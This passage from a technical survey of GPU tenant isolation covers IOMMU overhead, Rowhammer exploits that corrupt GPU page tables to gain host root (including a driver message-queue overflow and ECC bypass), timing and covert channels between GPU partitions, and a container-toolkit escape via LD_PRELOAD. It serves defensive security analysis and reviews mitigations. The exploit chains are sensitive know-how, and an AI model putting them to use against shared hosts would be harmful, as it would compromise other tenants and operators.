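| Rajapaksha and colleagues, 16 parallel streams | Mellanox ConnectX-6, 200 Gb/s | deferred | 99.9% |
| | | strict | 71% |

In the 2024 test at 200 Gb/s, strict mode still reduced throughput substantially, from 198 to 140 Gb/s. The loss was smaller than in the earlier test, but this doesn't prove that strict mode's overhead has fallen, because the workloads and machines differed.

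Deferred mode can reduce throughput too. Farshin, Rizzo and colleagues (2023) also tested at 200 Gb/s in *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* and found that IOTLB misses reduced throughput by up to 20% compared with no IOMMU. They recommend, among other things, reusing buffers in an order that keeps neighbouring addresses together. The two 200 Gb/s results are compatible if one workload caused many more misses than the other.

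*Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection* (Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) focuses on reducing the overhead of each miss rather than only preventing misses. It reports that its method provides the strongest level of safety and removes nearly all of the overhead, with no new host hardware and few operating system changes. It also cites studies of production data centres in which existing protection greatly increased the longest delays. If the result carries over to GPUs, operators would have much less reason to choose deferred mode.

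Other papers propose more extensive changes. *GMEM* (Zhu, Cox and Rixner, 2023) moves device memory management into the operating system's main memory manager. Its IOMMU driver received 54% more network traffic than standard Linux and used 32% less processor time. *sIOPMP* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a hardware checker for more than 1,000 memory regions and reports 20% to 38% more network throughput than with IOMMU-based or software methods. *rIOMMU* (Malka, Amit and colleagues, 2015) describes an IOMMU for devices that process buffers in a fixed circular order. This design suits network cards better than GPUs, whose access patterns are less predictable.

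### Why large GPU copies behave differently

Invalidation should slow a GPU much less than it slows a network card, because a GPU usually moves more data through each mapping. Transferring a 256 MB buffer at 25 GB/s takes about 10.7 milliseconds. If the driver then unmaps the buffer and the kernel clears the IOTLB with one command, the wait adds about 1.1 microseconds, or 0.01%. The same data in 1,500-byte packets would require about 179,000 unmappings, and their invalidations would take 0.19 seconds if the IOMMU processed them one at a time.

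Many GPU programs avoid even the single invalidation by allocating a pinned buffer once and reusing it. With device assignment, ordinary copies inside the guest don't change the IOMMU tables, because the tables already cover the guest's memory. Markuze and colleagues expect strict mode to add little overhead to GPU workloads, because large transfers happen less often and most of the time goes into moving and processing the data. They base this on transfer sizes, not on a GPU benchmark.

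It is weaker for programs that use unified memory. If the driver creates and removes IOMMU mappings as it moves individual pages, the pattern of mapping and unmapping may look more like that of network traffic.

Long-lived mappings don't prevent IOTLB misses. Reading the 256 MB buffer in order requires 65,536 translations with 4 KB pages but only 128 with 2 MB pages. If each miss took 400 nanoseconds and the hardware handled them one by one, the smaller pages would add 26 milliseconds, more than twice the transfer time, while the larger pages would add only 0.05 milliseconds. Real hardware can overlap lookups and cache intermediate results, so the delay should be lower, but page size probably still matters more than invalidation mode for large GPU copies.

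Markettos and colleagues placed a bus analyser between an AMD RX 460 graphics card and its slot and recorded which host addresses the card used while running a game and a graphics benchmark. The GPU's accesses covered a much wider area of memory than those of the network card in the same study, which kept reusing a fairly small area. The GPU accessed small blocks separated by memory it didn't touch, and its accesses spread further when the workload no longer fitted in the card's 2 GB of memory.

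The researchers concluded that a GPU could put heavy pressure on a small IOTLB, and that rearranging its data to suit large pages might be difficult or slow. They recorded the GPU's memory accesses with the IOMMU off and over a slow PCI Express connection, so the study shows where the GPU reads and writes but not how much the IOMMU would slow it down. Loading model weights accesses memory in a more regular pattern than rendering a game, so large pages should suit it better.

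Long-lived mappings save time but leave memory exposed for longer. If a GPU driver keeps a staging buffer mapped for a week, the GPU can access it throughout, even when no transfer is in progress. Strict invalidation has no effect until the driver unmaps the buffer. On a container host, a reasonable compromise is to keep long-lived buffers on pages that contain nothing else, clear them before another customer uses them, and use strict mode for mappings that change.

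## Attacks by a compromised GPU, with the IOMMU off and on

A GPU needs write access to some host memory, however carefully the host manages its mappings. The fourth premise is that an attacker who controls the GPU can't use these pages to do harm. Four attacks published in 2026 test this premise. Each gives an ordinary GPU program control of the GPU, and together they cover hosts with the IOMMU off and on.

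In *Understanding the Security of Discrete GPUs* (2017), Zhu, Kim and colleagues altered an NVIDIA GPU's microcode, the software that runs on the card's own control processors, and gained full access to the host's physical memory. Loading altered microcode requires privileged access to the host, so their attack was better suited to hiding malware than to breaking in. The 2026 attacks instead start from a program with no special privileges.

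### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge and arrange the bits in rows. Accessing a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program accesses a row often enough before the chip refreshes its charges, some bits in the neighbouring rows change value. This effect is called Rowhammer. The program never accesses the data it changes, so permission checks on that data don't prevent the change.

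The GDDR6 memory on NVIDIA's workstation cards refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four such cards and found minimums of 12,300 to 15,800 accesses for the first bit flip. The chips also detect rows with unusually heavy use and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by accessing many decoy rows, which hide the few that cause the flips.

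GPUHammer (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, an RTX A6000. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* (2026) that it produced eight bit flips across four of the card's 384 memory banks. The GPUHammer team used the flips to corrupt a neural network's weights, which made its answers less accurate. The damage stayed in GPU memory, and the host was never at risk. NVIDIA's security notice of July 2025 recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits.

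### How one flipped bit gives control of the GPU

The 2026 attacks target the GPU's page tables, which are normally stored in the same GPU memory as program data. In the format that *GPUBreach* (Lin et al.) describes, bit 8 of a page table entry is the lowest bit of the page address and represents 4 KB (2¹² bytes). Flipping address bit *b* therefore changes the address by 2^(b+4) bytes. Flipping bit 20 changes it by 16 MB, and flipping bit 31 changes it by 32 GB.

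The attack succeeds when the damaged entry points to another of the attacker's page tables. An entry that points to a random page is of little use. The attacker's program can then write to that table as if it were ordinary data, adding whatever entries it likes. Each new entry gives the program access to another page of its choice, so it needs no more bit flips.

The program can also switch an entry's aperture field from GPU memory to host memory, which makes the GPU send requests to any host address the program chooses. Whether those requests succeed depends on the IOMMU.

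The NVIDIA driver first puts page tables in a limited area away from program data. Once that area is full, new page tables can end up in the memory that programs use. Both research groups found ways to cause this and to place a page table where they knew a bit would flip.

An attacker who controls GPU memory can do serious harm without attacking the host. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues recovered a secret key from another program in 44 of 1,000 runs of NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library. They also changed a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's mathematics libraries, which reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The IOMMU can't block either attack because neither sends a forged request to the host.

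### GDDRHammer and GeForge, with the IOMMU off

Hu and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards from two generations with ECC off, the default for these cards. They produced an average of 129 bit flips per bank on 16 RTX A6000 cards from the older Ampere generation, compared with two for GPUHammer. These cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. The newer Ada cards had no flips.

About 9% of the flips were usable against page tables. The full attack ran on a workstation with an AMD EPYC 7763 processor, an RTX A6000 and NVIDIA driver 560.35.05. A victim program placed a secret in host memory, and the attacking program read and overwrote it from the GPU. This took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, excluding the earlier search for a suitable flip. The victim program also printed the secret's address. A real attacker would have to search for it, which would mainly take more time,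 since the attack makes all of host memory readable.

Wan's *GeForge* describes an attack that uses a similar weakness to reach the same result. A single bit flip is enough to make an entry one level higher in the GPU's tables point to a forged page table. The attack also produced flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, and it gives the attacker root privileges, meaning full control of the host's operating system.

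Both attacks on the host ran with the IOMMU disabled, according to *GPUThor*'s survey of earlier work. Wan lists "Without IOMMU" as the condition for reading and writing host memory. Andrew Kwong, who worked on GDDRHammer, said in CCStartup's *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) that an IOMMU "can simply restrict the GPU from accessing sensitive memory locations on the host".

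He is right about this kind of attack, as long as the IOMMU isn't in identity mode. GDDRHammer and GeForge therefore show what happens when the first premise fails, but they do not test the fourth.

GDDRHammer and GeForge said that enabling the IOMMU would fix the vulnerability, CCStartup reported on April 2, 2026. The next day, as Schneier noted in an update, a third attack appeared that works with the IOMMU on.

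### GPUBreach, with the IOMMU on

Lin and colleagues ran the third attack, GPUBreach, on a machine with an AMD Ryzen 5945WX processor, Ubuntu 22.04.5, an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of Samsung memory, and NVIDIA driver 580.95.05. The IOMMU was on and ECC was off. They justified the ECC setting by pointing to two cloud providers that rent A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

A search of six memory banks found 34 bit flips. Nine were suitable for the attack, or about one for every three hours of preparation. After this preparation, the program took control of GPU memory in 17 seconds on average.

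The IOMMU then worked as intended and confined the GPU to the host memory that the driver had mapped for it. That memory includes queues of messages from the GPU's management processor, records of GPU page faults, and small variables that the GPU and the driver use to coordinate. In normal operation, only trusted parts of the GPU write to these buffers. The driver acts on their contents, and in dozens of places it does so without checking them.

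One such place is the message queue. Each entry is 4 KB, and a long message can fill several. The first entry contains the message's length. Before using a message, the driver copies it to a private area with room for 16 entries. The driver checks that enough entries have arrived, but not that they will fit. If the stated length is more than 16 entries, the copy runs past the end of the private area and overwrites the driver's control data, including addresses the driver will later use.

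The attacker writes a false message into the queue from the GPU. The driver copies the message, overwrites its own control data and then stores a four-byte value at an address the attacker has chosen. The attacker uses this write to change the kernel's record of who owns the attacking program, which gives the program root privileges.

| Stage | Who accesses memory | What the IOMMU does |
|---|---|---|
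| The program rewrites its GPU page tables | the GPU, within its own memory | nothing, because no request reaches it |
| The program puts a false message in the driver's queue | the GPU, in host memory | permits the write, because the driver mapped the queue for this purpose |
| The driver copies the message past the end of its private area | the processor | nothing, because it checks only devices |
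| The driver changes the program's privileges | the processor | nothing |

Only one stage of the attack involves the IOMMU, and the request at that stage passes every check the IOMMU can apply. Strict invalidation wouldn't help, because the queue is in use and has to stay mapped. Better page alignment wouldn't help either, because the GPU must be able to write messages to the queue, and the IOMMU can't check whether those messages make sense.

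Markettos and colleagues had earlier exploited the same kind of trust in *Thunderclap* by attaching custom hardware to the machine. In GPUBreach, a user program exploits that trust through the GPU already installed.

Besides the flipped bit, the attacker needs to know where the kernel's data lies in memory. Lin and colleagues assume the attacker can learn this, citing published side-channel attacks. The attack damages the message queue, so the GPU needs a reset afterwards, but the kernel remains stable and the attacker keeps root.

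The conditions for the attack are as follows:

| Feature | Does GPUBreach work with it off? | Does it work with it on? |
|---|---|---|
| ECC on the GPU | yes | no |
| Unified virtual memory | no | yes |
| IOMMU | yes | yes |
| MPS | yes | yes |
| MIG | yes | unknown |
| Confidential computing on the GPU | yes | unknown |

The row for unified virtual memory follows the paper's text, where the attack clearly needs this feature. The paper's table has the two answers swapped, apparently by mistake. NVIDIA's vGPU software disables unified virtual memory when several virtual GPUs time-share a card, so GPUBreach as published doesn't apply there.

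The driver flaw affects more systems than the bit flips do. Lin and colleagues confirmed it in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and it doesn't depend on the GPU model. They also tested the host attack on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, simulating a bit flip because neither card produced any. Any other flaw that let a tenant write to GPU page tables would presumably work as well as Rowhammer.

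### GPUThor and error correction

The "no" for ECC in the table held until August 2026. A GPU with ECC enabled stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips, however, can look the same as a single flip in a different bit. The hardware then changes that correct bit and continues with four wrong bits.

Earlier attacks produced so few bit flips that two in the same 16 bytes were very unlikely. Lin and colleagues found that these attacks were weak because a GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row, so it accessed the rows next to the target only slightly more often than the decoys. GPUThor avoids the merging and accesses those rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. On four Ampere workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared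 with GDDRHammer's average of about 1,000.

With ECC off, GPUThor mainly saves time. On the A6000, finding a suitable flip and taking control of GPU memory took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's access pattern and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

Lin and colleagues used only the A6000 for the attack on ECC, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards didn't let them turn ECC on. Across four banks, they caused 94 double errors and one triple error. The triple error and 26 of the double errors fell in useful parts of a page-table entry. The kind of error determines whether the attacker also needs the IOMMU off.

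After a triple error, the hardware reports a successful repair and the program continues. The attacker has as much time as it needs and can then use GPUBreach's attack on the driver. This gave root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

The hardware detects a double error, but the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the GPU's programs, and the GPU keeps using the corrupted page table until then. Ten milliseconds is too short for GPUBreach's attack on the driver. With the IOMMU off, however, the attacker's program can write directly to the kernel's record of the program's privileges in less than a millisecond. The attacker remains root after the GPU crashes.

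Together, the four attacks give this picture for a host that runs the GPU driver itself:

| | IOMMU off | IOMMU on, with restricted mappings |
|---|---|---|
| ECC off | host falls (GDDRHammer, GeForge) | host falls (GPUBreach) |
| ECC on, double error | host falls (GPUThor) | GPU crashes, with no demonstrated attack on the host |
| ECC on, triple error | host falls (GPUThor) | host falls (GPUThor) |

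The A6000 is the only card for which the experiments support a claim of root access with ECC on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports it for all four. The A5000 may well be easier to attack, since it had two triple errors in four banks even before anyone looked for them with ECC on, but the A4000 and A4500 had no triple errors.

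A search of four banks, only about 1% of those on an A6000, found one triple error. An attacker with more time could search the rest. On the tested card, finding usable errors without setting off ECC's alarms took about four days, which is within reach of a tenant who rents part of a GPU by the month. The attack itself then took under two minutes.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or several other Ada cards, nor on the A30, which uses the stacked HBM2 memory common in data-centre GPUs. Those chips may have better defences, or they may need a different access pattern. GDDR6 cards also looked fairly safe until 2025.

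Double errors also make a shared GPU easy to disrupt. Lin and colleagues caused about one an hour on the A6000. Each one ends every program on the card, including those of other tenants, and requires a reset. Assuming each repair takes 0.3 hours, they estimate that the server would be unavailable 22.7% of the time. The claim about reading and altering data does not cover this kind of disruption.

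### What NVIDIA's guidance supports

NVIDIA published a new security notice on August 21, 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. In it, NVIDIA says that proper DMA isolation blocks or substantially limits the attack on the host.

A restricted IOMMU domain blocks GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's double-error attack. In these attacks the GPU writes directly to kernel memory, which the domain prevents it from reaching. The IOMMU doesn't stop GPUBreach or GPUThor's triple-error attack, both of which gain root access with it on.

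The IOMMU "substantially limits" GPUBreach in the sense that the GPU can reach only a few driver buffers instead of all of host memory, and the attacker needs a driver flaw as well as a flipped bit. But the outcome is the same as with the IOMMU off. An operator who read the guidance as a promise that the IOMMU protects a container host would be relying on the driver without knowing it.

The guidance would be accurate if the driver handled every message safely, but GPUBreach shows that versions up to 580.95.05 did not. A later driver could fix the known flaws without any change to the IOMMU or the GPU. The fourth premise might then hold, but someone would still have to check dozens of places in a large body of privileged code.

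### When the driver runs inside a guest

The vulnerable driver runs on the host when tenants use containers, but with device assignment it runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, which should greatly reduce the damage from an attack. None of the four papers demonstrates an attack on a cloud host from inside a guest, so the following is inferred from how device assignment works.

Suppose a host assigns an A6000 to a virtual machine with 256 GB of memory, and one of the guest's users runs GPUBreach. The message queue is in the guest's memory, and the guest's kernel makes the faulty copy. The attacker becomes root in the guest. But the processor's page tables confine the guest's kernel to the guest's memory, so the driver can't overwrite the host's memory.

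The attacker may not need the driver's flaw. The GPU can normally reach all of the guest's memory, so a corrupted GPU page table can point directly to the guest kernel's memory, much as in GDDRHammer. The IOMMU does not protect the guest from the GPU unless the guest uses an emulated IOMMU to restrict the GPU's access.

The attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor, in the GPU's handling of translated requests, or in other host software that reads what the GPU writes to get beyond the guest's 256 GB. While a guest has a whole GPU, the host attaches only the generic vfio-pci driver to it, which doesn't process the card's messages.

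*GPUThor* provides a little evidence. Lin and colleagues ran their ECC-off attack on the three rented cards from inside virtual machines and took control of GPU memory in about a minute. They don't report any effect on the provider's hosts, but they weren't trying to attack the hosts.

The risk to the host is less clear when tenants share a GPU. With virtual functions, the host's GPU driver still uses the physical function's source ID to communicate with the card. If a tenant could corrupt the page tables or firmware behind that function, false messages could reach the driver, and a flaw like the one GPUBreach exploited would threaten the host again. The danger is more direct with mediated devices on an older card. The whole card shares one domain, so a corrupted page-table entry could address the host driver's buffers.

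### Defences

Checking the driver's input is the most direct repair for the fourth premise. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, copy it to memory the GPU can't reach, and check lengths and positions there before using them. Copying first prevents a hostile GPU from changing a message after the driver checks it but before the driver uses it. Some existing checks on GPU fault records don't protect the released driver, because they are debugging aids left out of that version.

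Such checks protect the host from the GPU, but they don't protect other tenants' data in GPU memory, because the attacker controls that memory before it sends the first false message. Protecting that data requires keeping the GPU's page tables intact.

One way to protect page tables from Rowhammer is to store them far from program data, so that no program can hammer the rows next to them. The driver would have to know which rows are physically adjacent. Hu and colleagues found that rows can disturb others up to 15 positions away by address, because the chip's physical layout doesn't follow the order of the addresses. They used this to attack page tables across a 2 MB boundary that would otherwise have separated them from program data.

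*GPUBreach* also suggests disabling unified virtual memory or limiting the small pages it uses. Both make page tables harder to position, but limiting small pages could make access to data shared with the processor up to 256 times slower. It would also be an incomplete defence, because GDDRHammer placed its page tables using ordinary 2 MB pages.

The GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with each page table and refuse to use a table that fails the check. According to Lin and colleagues, this would stop their attack however many bits flipped. Memory chips that count accesses to each row and refresh its neighbours in time would prevent the flips themselves. Operators can't add either defence to the cards they already own.

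ECC is available now on the affected workstation cards. Its check bytes take up 6.25% of memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card. Hu and colleagues cite slowdowns of 3% to 10% and a loss of up to 12% in memory bandwidth. This overhead seems reasonable for a shared GPU because ECC stops the single-bit attacks. GPUThor's rarer multi-bit errors remain, but most of them crash the GPU, which draws attention to the attack.

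ECC and a restricted IOMMU protect the host better together than either does alone. Any of the 26 usable double errors could have given an attacker control of the host with the IOMMU off, but only the triple error did with it on. An attack is still possible with both protections, but it takes a much longer search.

Operators can use that time to look for signs of an attack, such as a sudden rise in the number of corrected errors or of rows the GPU has taken out of service. Lin and colleagues warn that both signals are incomplete, because the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand and a triple error doesn't cause the GPU to take the row out of service. Attackers can also detect corrected errors, as Lin and colleagues did by timing their own GPU program, which took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when ECC repaired a flip.

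## GPU memory, GPU links, timing and software flaws that the IOMMU does not cover

The fifth premise, that everything of value lies behind the IOMMU, doesn't hold on a server that runs AI models. The model's weights, the customers' prompts and the key-value cache (intermediate results that a language model stores for each token to avoid recomputing them) are mainly in GPU memory, which the IOMMU doesn't guard. Lin and colleagues also read a language model's weights from GPU memory after corrupting the GPU's page tables.

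The premise is therefore false for most AI serving, and this data depends on other controls.

### Data left behind by an earlier program

A GPU program runs as a series of short functions called kernels, which are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Each block of processors on the GPU has a small, fast scratch area called local memory. If nothing clears this area between kernels, the next kernel can read what the last one left there, even if the two belong to different users.

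Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from a security company, documents this flaw on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The attacking GPU function can be less than ten lines long. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 blocks with 64 KB of local memory each, it collects about 5.5 MB at a time. A language model with seven billion parameters runs through about 33 layers, so the attacker can collect roughly 181 MB per query. The attack recovers the model's answer in three steps:

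1. The attacker collects leftovers from several queries. These include about 80 MB of weights per pass through the model, enough to identify which public model the victim is using.
2. The attacker waits for the model's last layer. Its input is only about 4 KB, so all of it fits in local memory.
3. The attacker downloads the same public model, applies its last layer to the stolen input and obtains the victim's text.

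The attack worked between containers, though the recovered text had a few wrong or missing words. It needs a model with public weights, and the researchers had replaced one of the victim program's multiplication routines with a version that keeps the whole input in local memory. They argue that this is the more common way to write such a routine.

NVIDIA confirmed its GPUs were not affected, possibly because earlier research had already exposed similar leaks in them. AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several processes at once.

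Trail of Bits thought that virtual machines on a partitioned GPU were probably safe, but had no conclusive evidence. AMD has since released fixes for leaks between virtual machines on two of its data-centre GPUs, the MI300X (May 2024) and the MI210 (June 2025). This suggests that partitioning alone was not enough.

The control for this class of flaw is to clear memory before another tenant's work can run. One open-source AMD driver cleared local memory with a separate GPU function, but an attacker's function could run just before it. An operator also has to clear the GPU's main memory before giving the card to a new customer, because changing the IOMMU domain does not clear it.

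### A translation cache that GPU partitions share

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that all instances under NVIDIA's MIG share the last level of the cache that holds the results of the GPU's own page-table lookups. The IOMMU caches its lookups in the IOTLB in much the same way.

One instance can't read another's data through the shared cache, but it can detect the other's activity with Prime+Probe. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own translations, waits, and then times its accesses to the same addresses. A slow access means another instance's translation has pushed out the attacker's.

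Attackers can use this in two ways. In a *side channel*, they observe an unsuspecting victim. In a *covert channel*, a program they already have inside the victim's environment, perhaps hidden in a downloaded library, sends data out by deliberately disturbing the shared component.

The covert channel worked with 99.8% accuracy on Puzl Cloud, a commercial platform that rents out MIG instances. Accuracy stayed above 99.5% while the victim trained a neural network. In a preliminary side-channel test, the researchers could always tell which of six machine-learning frameworks another instance was running.

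Separate virtual machines don't necessarily prevent such leaks. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked NVIDIA virtual GPUs that take turns on an A10 (*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, 2026). The last-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries, and each entry covers 32 MB with the 2 MB pages that virtual GPUs normally use for computing. An attacker would therefore need 64 GB of GPU memory to fill any chosen set, but a virtual GPU on this card typically has 4 to 12 GB.

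The researchers got around this by allocating memory through Vulkan, a graphics interface that provides 64 KB pages. Each entry then covers only 1 MB, so 2 GB is enough. They identified, with up to 91% accuracy, web pages that another customer was viewing on a virtual desktop.

The host can give each virtual machine on an A10 its own IOMMU domain, but that does not stop this attack, which never sends a forbidden request for host memory. NVIDIA concluded that the leak was not a bug and said that newer GPUs would isolate the translation cache better. Until they do, the way to protect a sensitive tenant is to give it a whole GPU.

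### Separating threads within one program

Some proposals add finer checks inside the GPU. *CAMI* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw that lets one thread of a GPU program read or overwrite another's private stack. (NVIDIA calls this stack "local memory", but it is different from the scratch area of the same name in LeftoverLocals.) The GPU normally adds an offset for each thread, so each reaches only its own stack. But the same memory also has an ordinary address, which any thread in the program can use to bypass the separation.

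CAMI would add the owner's thread number to each page-table entry for private memory. When a thread requests such a page, the GPU's memory unit compares the thread's number with the owner's and stops the thread if they differ. In a simulation of a 2017-generation NVIDIA GPU, the check blocked all three test attacks and slowed eight benchmark programs by an average of 1.3% and at most 4.7%.

The design could limit the damage if a malicious input exploited a bug in a program that serves many customers. It doesn't separate tenants, because it assumes the attacker and victim are threads of the same process. Its threat model also excludes timing leaks and attacks on the memory chips. A Rowhammer flip in the owner field could presumably defeat the check. No current GPU implements the design, so operators can't use it yet.

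### Traffic between GPUs over NVLink

Large models often run on several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. This traffic doesn't pass through the PCI Express root complex, so neither the IOMMU nor ACS can check it.

The GPU's page tables determine which peer memory a program can address. With device assignment, the tenant's driver writes those tables, so isolation between tenants has to be enforced at the links. In servers whose GPUs connect through NVSwitch, NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software programs the routes between GPUs, and the cloud operator uses it to divide the GPUs into partitions. Where GPUs connect directly, the operator can assign linked GPUs to the same tenant or disable the links between GPUs that belong to different tenants.

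*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports NVIDIA's position that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. An earlier experiment on Google Cloud shows that whether this is true depends on what counts as sharing. For *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Marquez and colleagues rented virtual machines with V100 GPUs. The attacker and the victim had separate GPUs, and the NVLink connection between them was not in use.

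NVIDIA's GPUs count the data that crosses their links, and one set of counters includes traffic from other users' programs. Newer drivers can hide the counters from ordinary programs, but a cloud customer may install an older driver in their own virtual machine. Researchers installed one and recorded the counters while another user's program rendered 3D images. They used the traffic pattern to identify which character the program was rendering, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications) above 88%.

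This experiment shows that an operator should disable unused links between tenants and enforce limits on the counters somewhere a guest can't undo them by changing its driver. It doesn't show that one tenant can access another's memory over NVLink, because the attacker never read the victim's data. It tested only second-generation NVLink, and no servers with NVSwitch.

The counters also have a defensive use. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) suggests monitoring NVLink traffic to detect attacks between GPUs. An operator could reserve the counters for the host and still monitor this traffic.

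### What the IOTLB reveals

Tenants with separate GPUs, separate domains and no NVLink connection may still share an IOMMU, and its translation cache can leak information. Tiemann and colleagues tested this on a Dell server with a Tesla T4 GPU and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reprogram, in slots behind the same IOMMU. The GPU ran a database, and the FPGA acted as the attacker.

When the FPGA read host memory, an IOTLB miss took 65 to 85 of its clock cycles longer than a hit. At 200 MHz, that is 325 to 425 nanoseconds, which the FPGA could measure easily. It then applied Prime+Probe:

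1. The FPGA read from 118 pages of its own memory, enough to push other devices' translations out of the IOTLB.
2. The GPU ran a database query. Its DMA requests needed translations too, and these displaced 18 to 20 of the FPGA's.
3. The FPGA read from its pages again and counted the slow accesses.

The IOMMU permitted every request, because each device accessed only its own memory. The FPGA could detect whether the GPU had run a query but little else, since queries that returned no rows, one row and 409,600 rows left the same trace. When it measured during the query, the FPGA could also detect that queries with larger results ran longer.

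The leak was small for two reasons. The processor fetched the results from the GPU without DMA, so the transfer never used the IOTLB. GPUs also tend to copy data in bulk, which produces much the same pattern of addresses whatever the data contains. Tiemann and colleagues conclude that an attacker learns little more than whether the neighbouring device is in use.

They also gave the attacker an advantage by finding the 118 pages with a kernel module that cleared the IOTLB on command, which requires root access to the host. Without the module, the best sets of pages displaced a chosen translation 82% of the time. The GPU could still send a short message without errors to the FPGA in another virtual machine, though the signal was noisier.

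The most reliable defence is to put tenants that do not trust each other behind different IOMMUs. On Linux, `/sys/class/iommu/` lists the devices that each IOMMU manages. Separating tenants this way can reduce how many a server can host. If a server has eight GPU slots and four IOMMUs that manage two slots each, it can host only four single-GPU tenants instead of eight.

The alternatives have costs of their own:

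| Defence | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The hypervisor gives tenants I/O addresses that use different parts of the IOTLB | may not work for devices that need one continuous range of addresses |
| New hardware reserves part of each IOTLB set for each tenant | needs a new IOMMU, and leaves each tenant a smaller cache |
| New hardware keeps chosen translations out of the IOTLB | every access to those pages is as slow as a miss |
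| The GPU uses ATS and its own translation cache | the IOMMU has to trust the addresses the GPU marks as translated |
| Programs access memory in the same pattern whatever the data | common in cryptography, difficult for databases |

For most operators, a one-bit leak probably doesn't justify leaving half the GPU slots empty. The leak matters more for a tenant that needs to hide when it is active.

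### Finer timing leaks

Tiemann and colleagues expected such leaks to become more serious as faster links encouraged devices to make small, data-dependent reads of host memory. NVIDIA's GH200 joins an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU through a fast, cache-coherent link, so its GPU can make such reads in place. After 256 reads from a region, the driver moves the 64 KB page the GPU used last into GPU memory.

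Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GPU has only 256 counters for these reads and that all MIG instances share them. If one tenant uses up the counters in a set, a neighbour's count starts again from zero and its page moves later than expected. The tenants also share the driver that moves the pages, so delays in the driver reveal what others are doing.

The researchers used the driver delays to distinguish language models with about 90% accuracy or better and estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. The delays also revealed some activity by a tenant using only the processor.

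Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA, which replied that the leak was coarse and not a security issue. The researchers object that the attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. In their tests, the tenants were containers with separate MIG instances. This is the strongest separation available on a shared GH200, because NVIDIA's vGPU software doesn't support Arm machines. The remaining control is to give each tenant a whole GH200.

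Ordinary servers have a similar problem. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, studies memory barriers, which force earlier memory accesses to finish before later ones begin. On H100 and H200 GPUs, launching a GPU function triggers a barrier that slightly slows certain reads in every other MIG instance. A language model launches thousands of functions while it answers a prompt, so an attacker who measures how long these reads take can see the timing of the model's work.

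On an H100, the researchers identified which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94%. For one small model, they determined the exact length of answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. This accuracy depends on the victim processing one prompt at a time. If it processes several together, an attacker may see the answer lengths but can't reliably match them to prompts. Other busy tenants also add noise.

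A victim can hide the signal by renting a second instance and running a program there that triggers barriers at random. Merging many short GPU functions into fewer long ones would also help, but takes a lot of engineering work. Blocking one channel doesn't close the rest. *Veiled Pathways* describes another channel between MIG instances, based on changes in the speed of the GPU's memory.

None of these side channels revealed the text of a prompt or answer. A covert channel can carry any data that the hidden sender can read, but slowly. The table applies the reported rates to a 256-bit encryption key and to the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model, ignoring errors:

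| Shared component | Work | Rate | 256-bit key | 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between programs in one virtual machine | *NVBleed* | 70.6 kb/s | 4 ms | 6 months |
| GPU translation cache | *TunneLs for Bootlegging* | 31 kb/s | 8 ms | 14 months |
| Page-migration counters | *PAGE404* | 8.5 kb/s | 30 ms | 4 years |
| Memory barriers | *Behind Bars* | 1.57 kb/s | 0.2 s | 23 years |
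| IOTLB, sending text | *IOTLB-SC* | 7.6 b/s | 34 s | 4,700 years |

These channels therefore put keys and passwords at much greater risk than a large model's weights. This program ran a database query for about 0.3 seconds for each 1 it sent, so a GPU program built for the purpose could send data through the IOTLB faster.

### Escapes through the container software

An attacker who escapes from a container needs none of these channels. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is the software that makes a host's GPUs available inside containers. Part of it runs on the host with full privileges while a container is starting. CVE-2025-23266, a critical flaw disclosed in July 2025, let a malicious container take over that part:

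1. The attacker builds a container image that contains a malicious library and sets `LD_PRELOAD`, an environment variable that tells Linux to load a chosen library into any program it starts.
2. When the host starts the container, the toolkit runs a privileged helper program outside it to prepare the GPU. The helper inherits the variable from the image.
3. Linux loads the attacker's library into the helper, and the attacker's code runs as root on the host.

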